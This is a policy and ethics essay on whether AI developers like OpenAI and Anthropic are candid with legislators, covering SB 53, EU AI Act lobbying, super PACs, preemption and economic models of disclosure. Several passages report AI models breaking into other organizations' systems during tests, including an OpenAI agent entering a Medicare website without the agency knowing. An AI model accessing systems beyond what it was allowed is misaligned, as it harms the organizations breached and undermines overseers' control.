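The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and a few other business groups opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. In a joint letter, these three groups complained that the bill covered mainly large developers and so ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models." They said this had also been their position on SB 1047, and both Newsom's veto message and the expert group he later appointed had raised a similar concern. An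 official who had read the NetChoice letter a year earlier might still have been surprised to see business groups call the harms "very real" rather than "theoretical," though the two letters came from different associations, so no association contradicted itself.

Several of the joint letter's claims about SB 53 were half-truths. The associations wrote that the bill "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", but that is the maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. They objected to sending the state risk summaries every three months without mentioning that a developer may propose another reasonable schedule. They also quoted the governor's expert group as warning against "this level of disclosure", but the quoted passage was about releasing details of specific vulnerabilities, whereas the summaries go confidentially to a state office. A careful staff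 member could have caught each of these in a few minutes with the bill open, which is probably why such claims do less damage than an unsupported forecast.

### The forecasts after the veto

Forecasts that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California cannot be tested, because the governor vetoed the bill. The industry's later growth does not prove that the veto saved it or that the fears were unfounded.

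SB 53 is only a weak test of whether SB 1047 would have driven companies out of California. It lacks the shutdown duty, audits and special liability for catastrophes that opponents of SB 1047 thought most costly. If every large developer stays in California under SB 53, that will be some evidence against the claim that any state safety law drives companies away, but little evidence about the effect SB 1047 would have had. If a company does leave, it might be for another reason, such as cheaper offices.

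Anthropic's forecast did not depend on the bill, so it can be checked against events. Its window of one to three years ends in August 2027. By the summer of 2026, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, which suggests that Anthropic was right about cyber capabilities. But those break-ins were accidents, and the forecast was about people deliberately misusing the models.

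An investigator could still establish whether the companies believed their own predictions. If OpenAI had drawn up a plan to move staff, or had estimated what compliance would cost, Kwon might have been honestly reporting what the company expected when he wrote "would." If nobody at the company had studied the question, he was repeating Lofgren's worry without the uncertainty she had expressed.

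## Public support for regulation and private lobbying against it

A public-private gap is a difference between the regulation a company supports in public and what it asks officials for elsewhere. Anyone can compare Altman's call for licensing with OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, because both are public. The comparison is harder when a company makes its second request in a private meeting or leaves someone else to make it. A public-private gap is a failure of candor only if it gives an official a false belief about what the company wants or would accept, though critics tend to call any such gap hypocrisy.

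### When a gap misleads

| What the company does | When this is candid | What would show a failure of candor |
|---|---|---|
| Supports regulation in general but objects to a particular bill | It names binding rules it would accept, and still accepts them once a legislature takes them up | An internal decision to oppose any bill with real force |
| Gives different messages to different audiences | Both messages can be true, and neither would surprise the other audience | Documents from about the same time that ask for incompatible things |
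| Leaves the opposition to a proxy | Officials know which company is behind the campaign | Payments, plus messages showing that the company approved the campaign while claiming to be neutral |
| Supports a weak rule in order to block a strong one | It admits that it wants the weak rule instead of the strong one | A plan to stop at the weak rule, while telling officials that it is a first step |

Most of the evidence in the last column is in company files, which outsiders rarely see. But they can see how a company responds when legislators change a bill to meet its stated objection. Its opposition should soften if it gave its real reason, but if it raises a new objection after each change, officials have grounds to doubt all of them.

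### OpenAI's white paper in Brussels

Three OpenAI employees met with European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's note, they asked how they could help and worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. Perrigo's source at the Commission recalled them saying that OpenAI was doing all it could to reduce the risks. They did not explicitly argue that the company should face lighter rules as a result.

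OpenAI came closer to making that argument in a seven-page white paper it sent to Commission and Council officials in September. The company described its safeguards at length, including a ban on generating images of specific individuals and work on tools to detect AI-made images, and called its approach "industry-leading". It then warned that the draft law might still "inadvertently" capture all its general-purpose systems. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, while conceding that people could use the model in high-risk ways.

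OpenAI asked for several changes:

- It wanted officials to scrap the amendment on text and images that could pass as human-made, and to rely on a separate duty to label AI content and tell users when they are dealing with an AI.
- It wanted exemptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person would then check.
- It wanted developers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

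The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the disputed amendment and the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It set a separate, shorter list of duties for "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. It also exempted systems that merely assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The text was Parliament's position for the last round of negotiations and was not yet law.

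"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another advocacy group. The documents don't show that OpenAI caused this outcome, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. Leufer's main complaint was that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to let lawmakers make them a legal minimum. That is a little unfair, since the company accepted a binding duty to label AI content, but he is right that the white paper used voluntary safeguards, which OpenAI could drop at any time, as a reason for lighter duties.

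OpenAI replied that the Act had "evolved substantially" since the white paper, and a spokesperson added that the company had supported the separate category for foundation models.

The white paper came eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, so it cannot show that OpenAI was asking for opposite things at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between, and could have concluded from them that its models needed stricter rules. OpenAI also did not mislead the Commission about what it wanted, since it stated its position in the white paper.

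The timing is a weaker defense against the charge that OpenAI misled people in 2023. That spring Altman called for regulation in Senate testimony and then in meetings with heads of government around the world. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had withdrawn its earlier requests, and his audiences could not have read them. He did make some of his disagreement public, saying in London that May that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he later took this back. Governments that followed the news therefore knew he disliked parts of the law, but not which clauses his company had tried to remove.

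This looks like a modest failure of candor toward the governments that heard Altman in 2023. It would be much more serious if evidence showed that in spring 2023 OpenAI was still privately seeking the changes it had wanted in 2022. Perrigo describes one meeting from that period, a March 31 demonstration of ChatGPT's safety features, and reports no request for amendments there.

### Super PACs and trade associations

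A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new network of super PACs called Leading the Future. According to Fortune (2025), the network had $100 million to support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the industry. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that the network's main super PAC had taken in $75.8 million by the end of June 2026, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each.

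The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $7.6 million against him, according to *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026). Public First Action, which had received $20 million from Anthropic, spent money to support him. Outside spending on the race passed $40 million, and Bores lost by just over 4,000 votes.

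On June 1, about three weeks before that primary, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that employees who donate "speak for themselves." It also said that it does not direct Leading the Future's work or have "visibility into their operations." Some OpenAI staff had pressed for a statement at a tense meeting in May with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

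The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating the network. The public evidence supports a weaker claim. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile of Lehane, cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that he took part in "initial conversations" about shaping industry-friendly policies. OpenAI's sentence about direction and visibility is in the present tense, so it could be true even if Lehane helped to plan the network in 2025. But if he did, the sentence is a half-truth, because a legislator who read only that sentence would probably think that OpenAI had never been involved with Leading the Future. Messages between Lehane, Brockman and the other founders could show whether he helped to plan it.

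Employees' donations are usually poor evidence of what a company wants. Fearn reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favors tighter safety rules. Brockman's donations are harder to dismiss because he is OpenAI's president and helps run the company. He is paying to defeat people who write strong rules, so a legislator who hears OpenAI's lobbyists ask for such rules can fairly ask which position will last.

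Anthropic's $20 million to Public First Action also funds political activity under another group's name. But the money came from the company itself, and the group supported a candidate whose views on frontier safety were close to Anthropic's public positions. So far, there is little gap between what Anthropic says in public and what it funds. There would be one if the group campaigned for something Anthropic would not argue for under its own name.

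Google and Meta had no listed position on SB 53 in September 2025. By May 2026, super PACs backed by the two companies had spent a combined $10.7 million on ten races for the California Legislature, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. This spending is consistent with neutrality on one bill, but legislators who receive such help, or see it go to a rival, learn that the donors are watching but not what the donors want, whereas a letter would at least give staff claims to check.

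Trade associations also hide differences between companies. NetChoice, whose members have included Google and Meta, and the American Innovators Network lobbied against the RAISE Act in the New York legislature. After they failed there, industry groups pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Membership alone does not show that Google or Meta asked for this campaign. A governor's aide could ask each company whether it agreed with the association, and a candid company would answer.

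### State laws as a floor or a ceiling

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt, or override, state AI laws. State legislatures had 741 AI bills pending at the time, so the worry about conflicting rules was reasonable. But the request would have replaced binding laws with a voluntary arrangement that, according to Fortune (2025), set no rules but offered companies "a single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government. The request was candid, because OpenAI said openly that it wanted state laws overridden.

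After Congress did not act, Lehane turned to a plan he calls "reverse federalism", in which OpenAI would help large states pass matching safety laws that together would work like a national standard. His reason, he told Politico, was that regulation was always going to come in states such as California, and the question was "what kind." He said he had modeled the plan on the industry's success with state privacy laws, many of which privacy advocates regard as giveaways because people cannot sue over violations.

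In New York, an effort to match another state's law weakened a stronger bill. After the legislature passed the RAISE Act, Hochul's office crossed out the text and replaced it with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). In Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, an anonymous source complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling." Bores blamed pressure from Big Tech, according to Fox News. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Politico that OpenAI had watered the bill down, largely by pressing Hochul to follow California. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI, which subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. But Lehane himself said that OpenAI had had particular success shaping both states'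 laws through their governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions.

In September 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI "has supported". A legislator in another state would probably assume the company backed these bills while lawmakers were still debating them. If Calvin is right, OpenAI supported the RAISE Act only after helping to weaken it, and Lehane's list is a half-truth, though a fairly mild one because he had discussed his influence on the law with Politico that spring.

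Lehane's post also supports a rule that OpenAI was not following. He wrote that OpenAI had advocated in California for "prompt written notice" to affected parties when a company's models get past another organization's security and materially access its protected systems. OpenAI had asked the state in late August to add rules to SB 53, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that safety might be only part of its intention. When Lehane's post appeared, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks, but it did not tell Services Australia until the next day. A company can sincerely support a rule it has just failed to meet, perhaps because of that failure. Still, it would have been very useful for Californian officials weighing the proposal to know that OpenAI had not yet given notice in such a case.

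### Do the federal proposals aim to block state laws?

Critics suspect that OpenAI requests national rules mainly to get rid of state ones, and its 2025 request for preemption supports that suspicion. In July 2026, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* warned states against "policy creep" and against managing significant national security risks. It also called many provisions of a draft House bill "thoughtful and worthy of support". The draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have required independent audits and incident reports, but it would also have preempted state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor. The super PACs that Brockman helps to fund were also campaigning for a national framework that would override the states. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s top strategist calls the state-by-state route reverse federalism*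 (2026) suggests that OpenAI's positions are consistent because the company cares about who writes the rules ("who holds the pen").

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint's most important requirements, such as severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on prerequisites it does not state. If Congress overrode state laws before those prerequisites were in place, developers would face neither state nor federal rules for a while. A company that wanted only to replace state laws with federal ones should be willing to keep the state laws until the federal ones work.

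OpenAI answered, in Lehane's September post, that states should keep legislating until Congress acts and that matching laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place." He endorsed four more California bills, on assessors of AI risk, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and the screening of gene-synthesis orders. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Altman gave no such explanation for his reversal on licensing. The endorsements came only after all four bills had passed the legislature, but they could still influence Newsom.

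The evidence from Illinois is more favorable to OpenAI. The state's law requires outside audits, which California's and New York's do not, and OpenAI endorsed it in May 2026 while lawmakers were still working on it. Calvin said he would have expected the company to push for a version without audits, and he called the endorsement a possible "deliberate reset". The company's support is narrower in Massachusetts, where Lehane endorsed the independent audits in a pending bill but not the whole bill. OpenAI and Anthropic had also taken opposite sides on a proposal for evaluations every four months.

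Wanting a federal law is not suspicious in itself. Bores thinks the best version of his law would be federal, but he told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists" (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). He and OpenAI disagree mostly about what should happen to state laws until a federal law passes.

Anthropic also prefers federal rules in principle but has been more willing to let state laws differ. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was skeptical of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, which OpenAI supported more than anyone else did. Skeptics, including Democrats and safety groups, feared the talks would let the industry police itself. Anthropic had its own bill, which leaked in October. Officials can compare the bill's clauses with the company's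 public statements, as they can with OpenAI's blueprint.

OpenAI's response to a bill in Congress may soon provide a better test of its motives. The Obernolte-Trahan draft developed into the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI backed in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By December 4 a revised version would no longer override stronger state laws, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If OpenAI keeps working for the revised bill, the suspicion that it mainly wanted to block state regulation will be much weaker. If it loses interest, critics will have good evidence for that suspicion, though the company might have other objections to the new text.

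### Research on the gap

The research so far does not measure how often AI companies ask for one thing in public and another in private. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, 13 described advocacy and nine described information management. The experts worried mostly about weak or missing regulation. Their answers help identify practices to investigate, but 17 people's impressions cannot show how common those practices are, and the interviews predate the super PACs and most of the state laws.

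Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work to influence regulation. Evaluations and alignment techniques, for example, may draw regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. OpenAI's white paper fits this description because it cited the company's safeguards as a reason not to class its models as high risk. Yew and Judge's argument is conceptual. They explain how safety work could serve this purpose but do not show that any particular company intended it to. The same work may also make models safer.

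A larger dataset comes from the European Commission's consultation on its AI plans in 2020 and 2021. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found 348 submissions that included both free text and answers to survey questions about safety, rights and whether AI systems can explain their decisions. They used a language model to score each text from 0 to 5 on the same three subjects. They then put both sets of scores on a common scale and subtracted the survey score from the text score.

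Relative to the other respondents, the 38 business associations scored 1.00 higher in their texts than in their survey answers, while the 15 public authorities scored 0.70 lower. These differences do not necessarily mean that business associations exaggerate their concern when they write to officials.

The study doesn't support that conclusion, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina say the gap is not a direct measure of strategic intent. The model checked whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the respondent was. An association that wrote three pages about safety rules because it thought them unnecessary would score high on the text and low on the survey. The two safety scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), even though the model's scores were nearly identical across five runs.

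Respondents also sent both the survey answers and the texts to the Commission in the same consultation, so neither was private in the way a meeting or an unpublished white paper is. They were writing before ChatGPT existed, about a law that was not yet final. To measure the gap between a company's public and private positions, researchers would need its speeches, its letters and the notes of its meetings on the same bill, which is roughly what Perrigo assembled for one company and one law.

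## Do statements to officials carry a heightened duty?

Critics who find a gap between a company's public and private positions usually assume that the company owed officials more than true statements. The company can reply that lobbying is advocacy, and that it owes legislators only the duty it owes everyone else, not to deceive them. A heightened duty to officials would be stricter than this ordinary one, and would mostly require developers to volunteer unfavorable facts that nobody has asked about.

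The argument for it has five premises:

1. Officials make decisions for other people, who bear the risk if those decisions are bad.
2. Officials need some facts that they can get only from developers.
3. Developers encourage officials to rely on them for those facts.
4. Some of the mistakes officials could make would be grave and hard to reverse.
5. Other safeguards, such as officials' skepticism and the presence of rival witnesses, do not reliably prevent those mistakes.

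The conclusion that developers owe officials more candor than they owe the public also depends on a fairly ordinary moral principle. Suppose a mechanic has told a school that it can count on him to look after its buses. The principal asks about the tires, and he truthfully says they are new, but he knows the brakes are failing. Most people would think he should mention the brakes, because the principal is deciding for the children, cannot inspect the brakes herself, and trusts him because he invited her to. His silence would matter much less if the school employed its own inspector.

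A premise for a heightened duty can be true of only some of the facts a developer knows, so the duty may cover only part of what companies tell officials.

### Deciding for other people

A legislator who votes on an AI bill helps decide how much risk millions of other people will run. Some officials clearly use the facts they are given. California committee staff, for example, changed SB 1047 because a trade association's letter had persuaded them on points about how developers train and release models. Legislators sometimes vote with their party or their donors whatever they hear, and misleading them may then not harm the public, but a developer cannot know in advance which officials will use a fact.

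The premise also weakens a common excuse for deceptive bargaining. Negotiators often lie about the worst price they would accept. Strudler argues in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* that the other side's consent cannot justify these lies, but that they can be justified if both sides have assumed the risk of deception in a suitably fair setting. Two companies negotiating a contract take that risk with their own money. A legislator may accept the risk of hearing slanted evidence as part of her job, but most of the people her vote affects have never heard of the bill and have not accepted that risk.

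However, everyone who lobbies is talking to people who decide for others. Senator Wiener did so when he defended SB 1047, and safety groups do so when they testify. This gives all of them a reason to be careful. If developers have a greater duty of candor than their critics, the reason must be that developers know more.

### What only developers know

Officials can learn about AI models from sources other than the developers. Universities, advocacy groups and government institutes study the models, and since June 2026 the US government has asked companies to let it test new ones before full release. If these sources were good enough, officials would hardly need the developers' own account.

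The best evidence that officials have other sources of information is Tran and colleagues' analysis of 2,664 comments on federal AI proposals. They estimate that a business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many and those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited no more research than businesses but over three times as much law. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and the associations that represent them may be dividing the work.

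They had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters do, as researchers had found in public health, but they found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of the 38 were businesses. Partly because of these results, they doubt that public comments alone let companies capture regulators.

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) introduced the term "information capture" for gaining control of a regulatory decision through excessive information and the burden of dealing with it. Older theories of capture assumed that companies won officials over with money or the promise of a job. Information capture can happen to officials who are determined to resist it, and it can happen even when no company intends it.

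American law generally requires an agency to consider every comment it receives, and sets no limit on length. A company that leaves an objection out of its comment may lose the right to raise it in court later, so its lawyers tend to include everything. Agency staff then struggle to keep up. So do public interest groups, which have less money and find it hard to explain to donors why a dispute over technical details is worth funding. Some of these groups drop out, leaving the agency facing one well-funded side that can also threaten to sue. That side can win by wearing the others down, without persuading anyone.

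Tran and colleagues' comparison tests only part of this. They held comment length constant, which is sensible for measuring how well commenters support their claims, but length is one of Wagner's main concerns. They also suggest that businesses rely more on their own experience and standing than on outside evidence. If so, fewer citations could mean that officials have to take more on trust. For example, a developer might write that "in our experience" a safety test takes six months, citing nothing, and the agency may have no other way to find out.

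Comment data also cannot show what companies say in private. Wagner explains that, under American court rulings, an agency that changes a proposed rule too much after publishing it may have to invite comments again, so agencies try to settle the details beforehand with the best-informed and most litigious companies. They generally do not have to log those conversations. Private talks can resume after the final rule, when a company sues and then negotiates a settlement. Wagner quotes a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who compared the public comment process to Kabuki theater, a stylized display of something that happens elsewhere.

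*Rulemaking in the Shade* examines informal communications with the EPA about its toxic air pollution standards, which cover more than 100 industries. Before the agency published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 such communications with it per rule, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups, a ratio of about 120 to 1. Industry also supplied about 81% of the formal comments and public interest groups 4%, a ratio of about 20 to 1, so the formal comments alone understate the imbalance.

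These figures are about air pollution, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI. They also don't show that the companies misled anyone. The EPA may have called many of them because they knew how their factories worked. Even then, the agency would have been depending on them, and that dependence developed where no opponent could hear what the companies said.

The premise therefore holds for a limited set of facts, including unpublished test results, incidents on a company's own servers, models it uses internally, and what it would do if a bill passed. It is false or nearly so for most other matters. Officials can read a bill themselves and ask economists whether it would drive companies out of the state.

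### Asking for trust

A developer could object that it never asked officials to rely on it. Committees invite its executives to testify and staff send it questions, but answering them does not make the company the government's adviser. Lobbyists also want officials to believe them, and few people think this alone obliges them to volunteer the weaknesses in their case.

Developers sometimes offer their inside knowledge as a reason to believe them. Anthropic did this when it appealed to its own threat research in its letter to Governor Newsom, as did OpenAI when it described its safeguards in its white paper for European officials. A letter that says only "we oppose this bill because Congress should act instead" does not rely on inside knowledge, so readers can judge the argument regardless of who wrote it.

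So a company invites more trust with some statements than with others. The premise therefore supports a rule against half-truths, under which a company that cites its testing to support its position should include the tests that went badly. It gives little support to a rule against pure omissions, because a company could avoid the duty by never mentioning its tests.

Some pure omissions are still wrong. OpenAI had not presented itself to Services Australia as an adviser on the security of Medicare's website, but it knew that its own agent had been inside the site and that the agency was unaware of this. Someone who sees smoke coming from a neighbor's roof should tell the neighbor, even if the neighbor has never relied on him, and he has a stronger reason to do so if he started the fire. The argument does not need the third premise in such cases, as long as the danger is serious and the company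 is nearly alone in knowing about it.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Legislatures can amend bad laws, and most of what companies tell them has nothing to do with catastrophe. A false impression of danger could also do serious harm, by leading to a law that delays useful medicines or entrenches the largest companies, and such a law might be hard to repeal. On this view, the stakes aren't a reason to disclose bad news in particular.

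If both overregulation and underregulation can do harm, officials have even more need of accurate statements and full test results, including the tests a model passed. The duty should cover facts that would reassure officials as well as facts that would alarm them. A company would also violate it by exaggerating a model's dangers to win a rule that hurt its smaller rivals.

The point about amending laws is weaker for some harms than for others. If a legislature underestimates the cost of a reporting rule, companies will complain and the legislature can fix the rule the next year. But if it wrongly believes that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, it may not discover the mistake until there is an attack. Governments also find it hard to withdraw a model once a company has released it for download.

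The case for a stricter duty is strongest for statements about catastrophic risk, security breaches and loss of control over models, where later remedies may not repair the harm. Altman's evasive answer to Senator Blackburn about copyright was misleading, but songwriters whose work OpenAI used without permission can still sue or receive payment under a later law. The ordinary duty not to deceive is enough to condemn that answer.

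### The defense of advocacy

The last premise is the most disputed, because many people think the political process already remedies one-sided evidence by letting the other side present its own.

The defense starts from the fact that legislators hear from interested parties all day, know what a technology company is likely to want, and discount its claims accordingly. They also hear from the company's opponents, who have a strong incentive to expose the weak points in those claims. Moreover, many legislative questions have no neutral answer. How much risk to accept for faster medical research is a matter of values, and a legislator may understand it better after hearing two committed advocates than after reading two careful summaries that try to be fair. American law gives petitioners wide latitude partly for these reasons.

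A special duty for developers could also make the process worse. If a company had to volunteer every weakness in its case while its critics could say what they liked, the testimony legislators heard might be slanted against the company instead of in its favor. Cautious lawyers might advise the company to say nothing. And an official who believed developers had a duty of candor might stop asking hard questions, which would be dangerous if some companies ignored the duty.

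Much of this defense holds for arguments and predictions. For facts that only one company knows, the defense depends on whether skepticism and competition can reveal them. Economists have studied both questions using models in which an interested party can hide evidence but cannot fake it.

### Why skeptical listeners can force disclosure

Suppose a firm has tested a model, and the results give a probability that the model is safe, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The firm wants a legislator's estimate of that probability to be as high as possible. It can show her the results or keep quiet. She knows that the firm has results and what it wants her to think.

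If every firm kept quiet, she would assume the average result, 50%. A firm with a result of 80% would then gain by disclosing it, and so would every other firm above 50%. Once those firms disclose, she knows that a silent firm's result is between 0% and 50%, so she assumes 25%. Now every firm above 25% wants to disclose, which lowers her estimate for the silent ones to 12.5%. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing, and she assumes that any silent firm has the worst possible result.

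Economists call this "unraveling", and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the argument around 1980. If it described legislatures well, no heightened duty would be necessary, because officials could treat every silence as an admission.

The argument fails if the legislator doesn't know whether the firm has any results. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that a firm with bad news can then hide among firms with no news. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, build on Dye's model, and their formula makes it possible to work out how much a firm can hide. A silent firm is either uninformed or concealing something, so the legislator's estimate is an average of the two possibilities:

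estimate after silence = P(no results, given silence) × 50% + P(hiding, given silence) × the average of the hidden results

A firm discloses its results if they are better than this estimate, so the cutoff for disclosure must equal the estimate it produces. If there is an even chance that any given firm ran the tests, the two are equal at √2 − 1, or about 41%.

An example with 1,000 firms confirms this. About 500 have no results, and for them 50% is the right estimate. Of the 500 with results, about 207 are below 41% and stay silent, and their average is about 20.7%. The average for all 707 silent firms is (500 × 50% + 207 × 20.7%) / 707, or about 41%. The legislator's reasoning is sound, and her estimate is right on average. But a firm whose own tests indicate a 5% chance that its model is safe can stay silent, and she will estimate that chance at 41%.

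If she becomes 90% sure that a firm has run the tests, the cutoff drops to about 24%. Knowing which tests a company ran is therefore very useful to an official, even before she knows the results. In June 2026 an Australian official could not have concluded anything from OpenAI's silence about the Medicare website, because nearly every company in the world was also silent about it, almost always because it had nothing to report.

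The models also assume that firms cannot lie. Kartik and colleagues justify this by supposing that false reports carry large penalties. That is reasonable for a company's statements to a federal agency, but a lie in a letter to a member of Congress about a bill is probably not a federal crime. So for some channels, the models overstate what skepticism can achieve.

### When rivals bring out the truth

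The other half of the defense relies on opponents. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the parties' interests, because her skepticism is enough to bring the information out. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate her need for expertise.

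Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the central condition as the requirement that some party must want the truth known, whatever it is. That party must also know the truth. Milgrom and Roberts, like most economists who have studied several informants at once, assume that all informed parties have the same information.

The debate over SB 1047 met this condition fairly well on questions about the bill's text. Founders claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, and Wiener had the text and a motive to correct them. When Wiener overstated the limits on the Attorney General's power, his opponents could have corrected him in the same way. Either mistake could be exposed without a heightened duty, though some officials may have read only one side.

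The condition does not hold for the safety testing that Senator Coons asked Altman about in 2023. Gary Marcus was on the panel and would readily have challenged Altman's answer, but he could not have known about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. OpenAI's competitors had a motive to expose the lapse but presumably did not know about it either. A developer's own employees are the people most likely to know its secrets and want officials to hear them, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers. But an employee who speaks risks their career, and may not know what the company has told a committee.

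A critic may still have independent evidence, for instance from testing a released model. Kartik and colleagues found that whether the threat of contradiction makes the company more forthcoming depends on the consequences of silence. If neither hiding nor revealing evidence carries any penalty or expense, adding a second informant does not change what the first one reveals, so the decision-maker gains only what the critic knows.

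Suppose a firm that hides results faces a penalty, such as a fine or a damaged reputation, that it considers as bad as losing ten percentage points of the legislator's confidence. In the example with an even chance that the firm ran the tests, the cutoff falls from 41% to about 32%, so firms between those figures now disclose. A penalty equivalent to 50 points would make every firm that ran the tests disclose.

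When concealment has such a cost, critics also lead companies to disclose more. A firm at the cutoff has results that put the chance of safety at 32%, but if it stays silent, the legislator will put that chance at about 42%. The firm expects a critic with independent evidence to move her estimate toward the truth, which on average means down toward 32%. It therefore gains less from silence and discloses more. Kartik and colleagues prove that this effect is general, and that the decision-maker always benefits from an extra informant when concealment is costly.

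The effect reverses when disclosure harms the firm, as it would if test results contained trade secrets. If showing its results hurts a firm as much as losing ten points would, it stays silent unless the results are better than about 52%, and it expects a critic's evidence to correct the legislator's low opinion without its having to disclose anything. The firm then discloses less when there are more critics, and the legislator can end up worse off than with one informant, even if the critic and the firm want opposite things.

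These results suggest that officials can combine adversarial debate with a duty of candor. A duty backed by a penalty makes concealment less attractive, and so makes debate work better. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. It's harder to say how large a penalty would matter to a frontier developer. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with these companies' revenues, though damage to a company's reputation might cost it far more.

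An unenforced duty could still be worse than none, because it could lead officials to trust firms too much. Suppose the duty leads an official to conclude that a silent firm has nothing to report, so she assumes that every silent firm's result is 50%. If every firm with results below 50% keeps quiet, she will overestimate the safety of their models more than she would have without the duty.

### The ethics of adversaries

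Economic models show when advocacy is likely to inform officials, but they cannot settle whether a company is entitled to mislead an official who should have known better. *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), by the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, is about professions, such as law and business, whose members claim that their roles permit acts that would otherwise be wrong.

A lobbyist might say that legislators know he is paid to persuade them, so he does them no wrong by leaving things out. Applbaum, quoted in Joseph Heath's *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), answers that "expectation of an adversary game does not imply consent to its rules" when people have poor alternatives to playing. Someone who buys a used car may expect the dealer to hide its defects, but this doesn't entitle the dealer to hide them. Legislators are in a similar position because they cannot regulate frontier models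 without dealing with frontier developers.

This answer permits some advocacy. On Heath's account, Applbaum thinks that adversarial behavior usually wrongs the people subjected to it, but that the benefits of the whole system may make it permissible, all things considered. A defense lawyer's conduct, for example, makes sense as part of a trial with a prosecutor and a judge. So a developer that defends its one-sidedness must show that the contest it has joined tends to produce good decisions. It can plausibly show this for public arguments about a bill's text, but not for omitting a failed test that no other participant could have discovered, because no one could contest the omission.

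Heath applies similar reasoning to business. Society lets companies compete in ways that would be unpleasant between friends, because competition on price and quality benefits everyone else. But this permission covers only the strategies that make competition beneficial. A company that profits by exploiting customers' ignorance is like an athlete who takes a drug that the rules have not yet banned. Heath gives the example of food advertised as "now fat free" when it never contained any fat. The claim is true and usually legal, but he considers it unethical because it works only by exploiting what buyers don't know. Selective emphasis in statements to officials likewise works by exploiting what the officials don't know.

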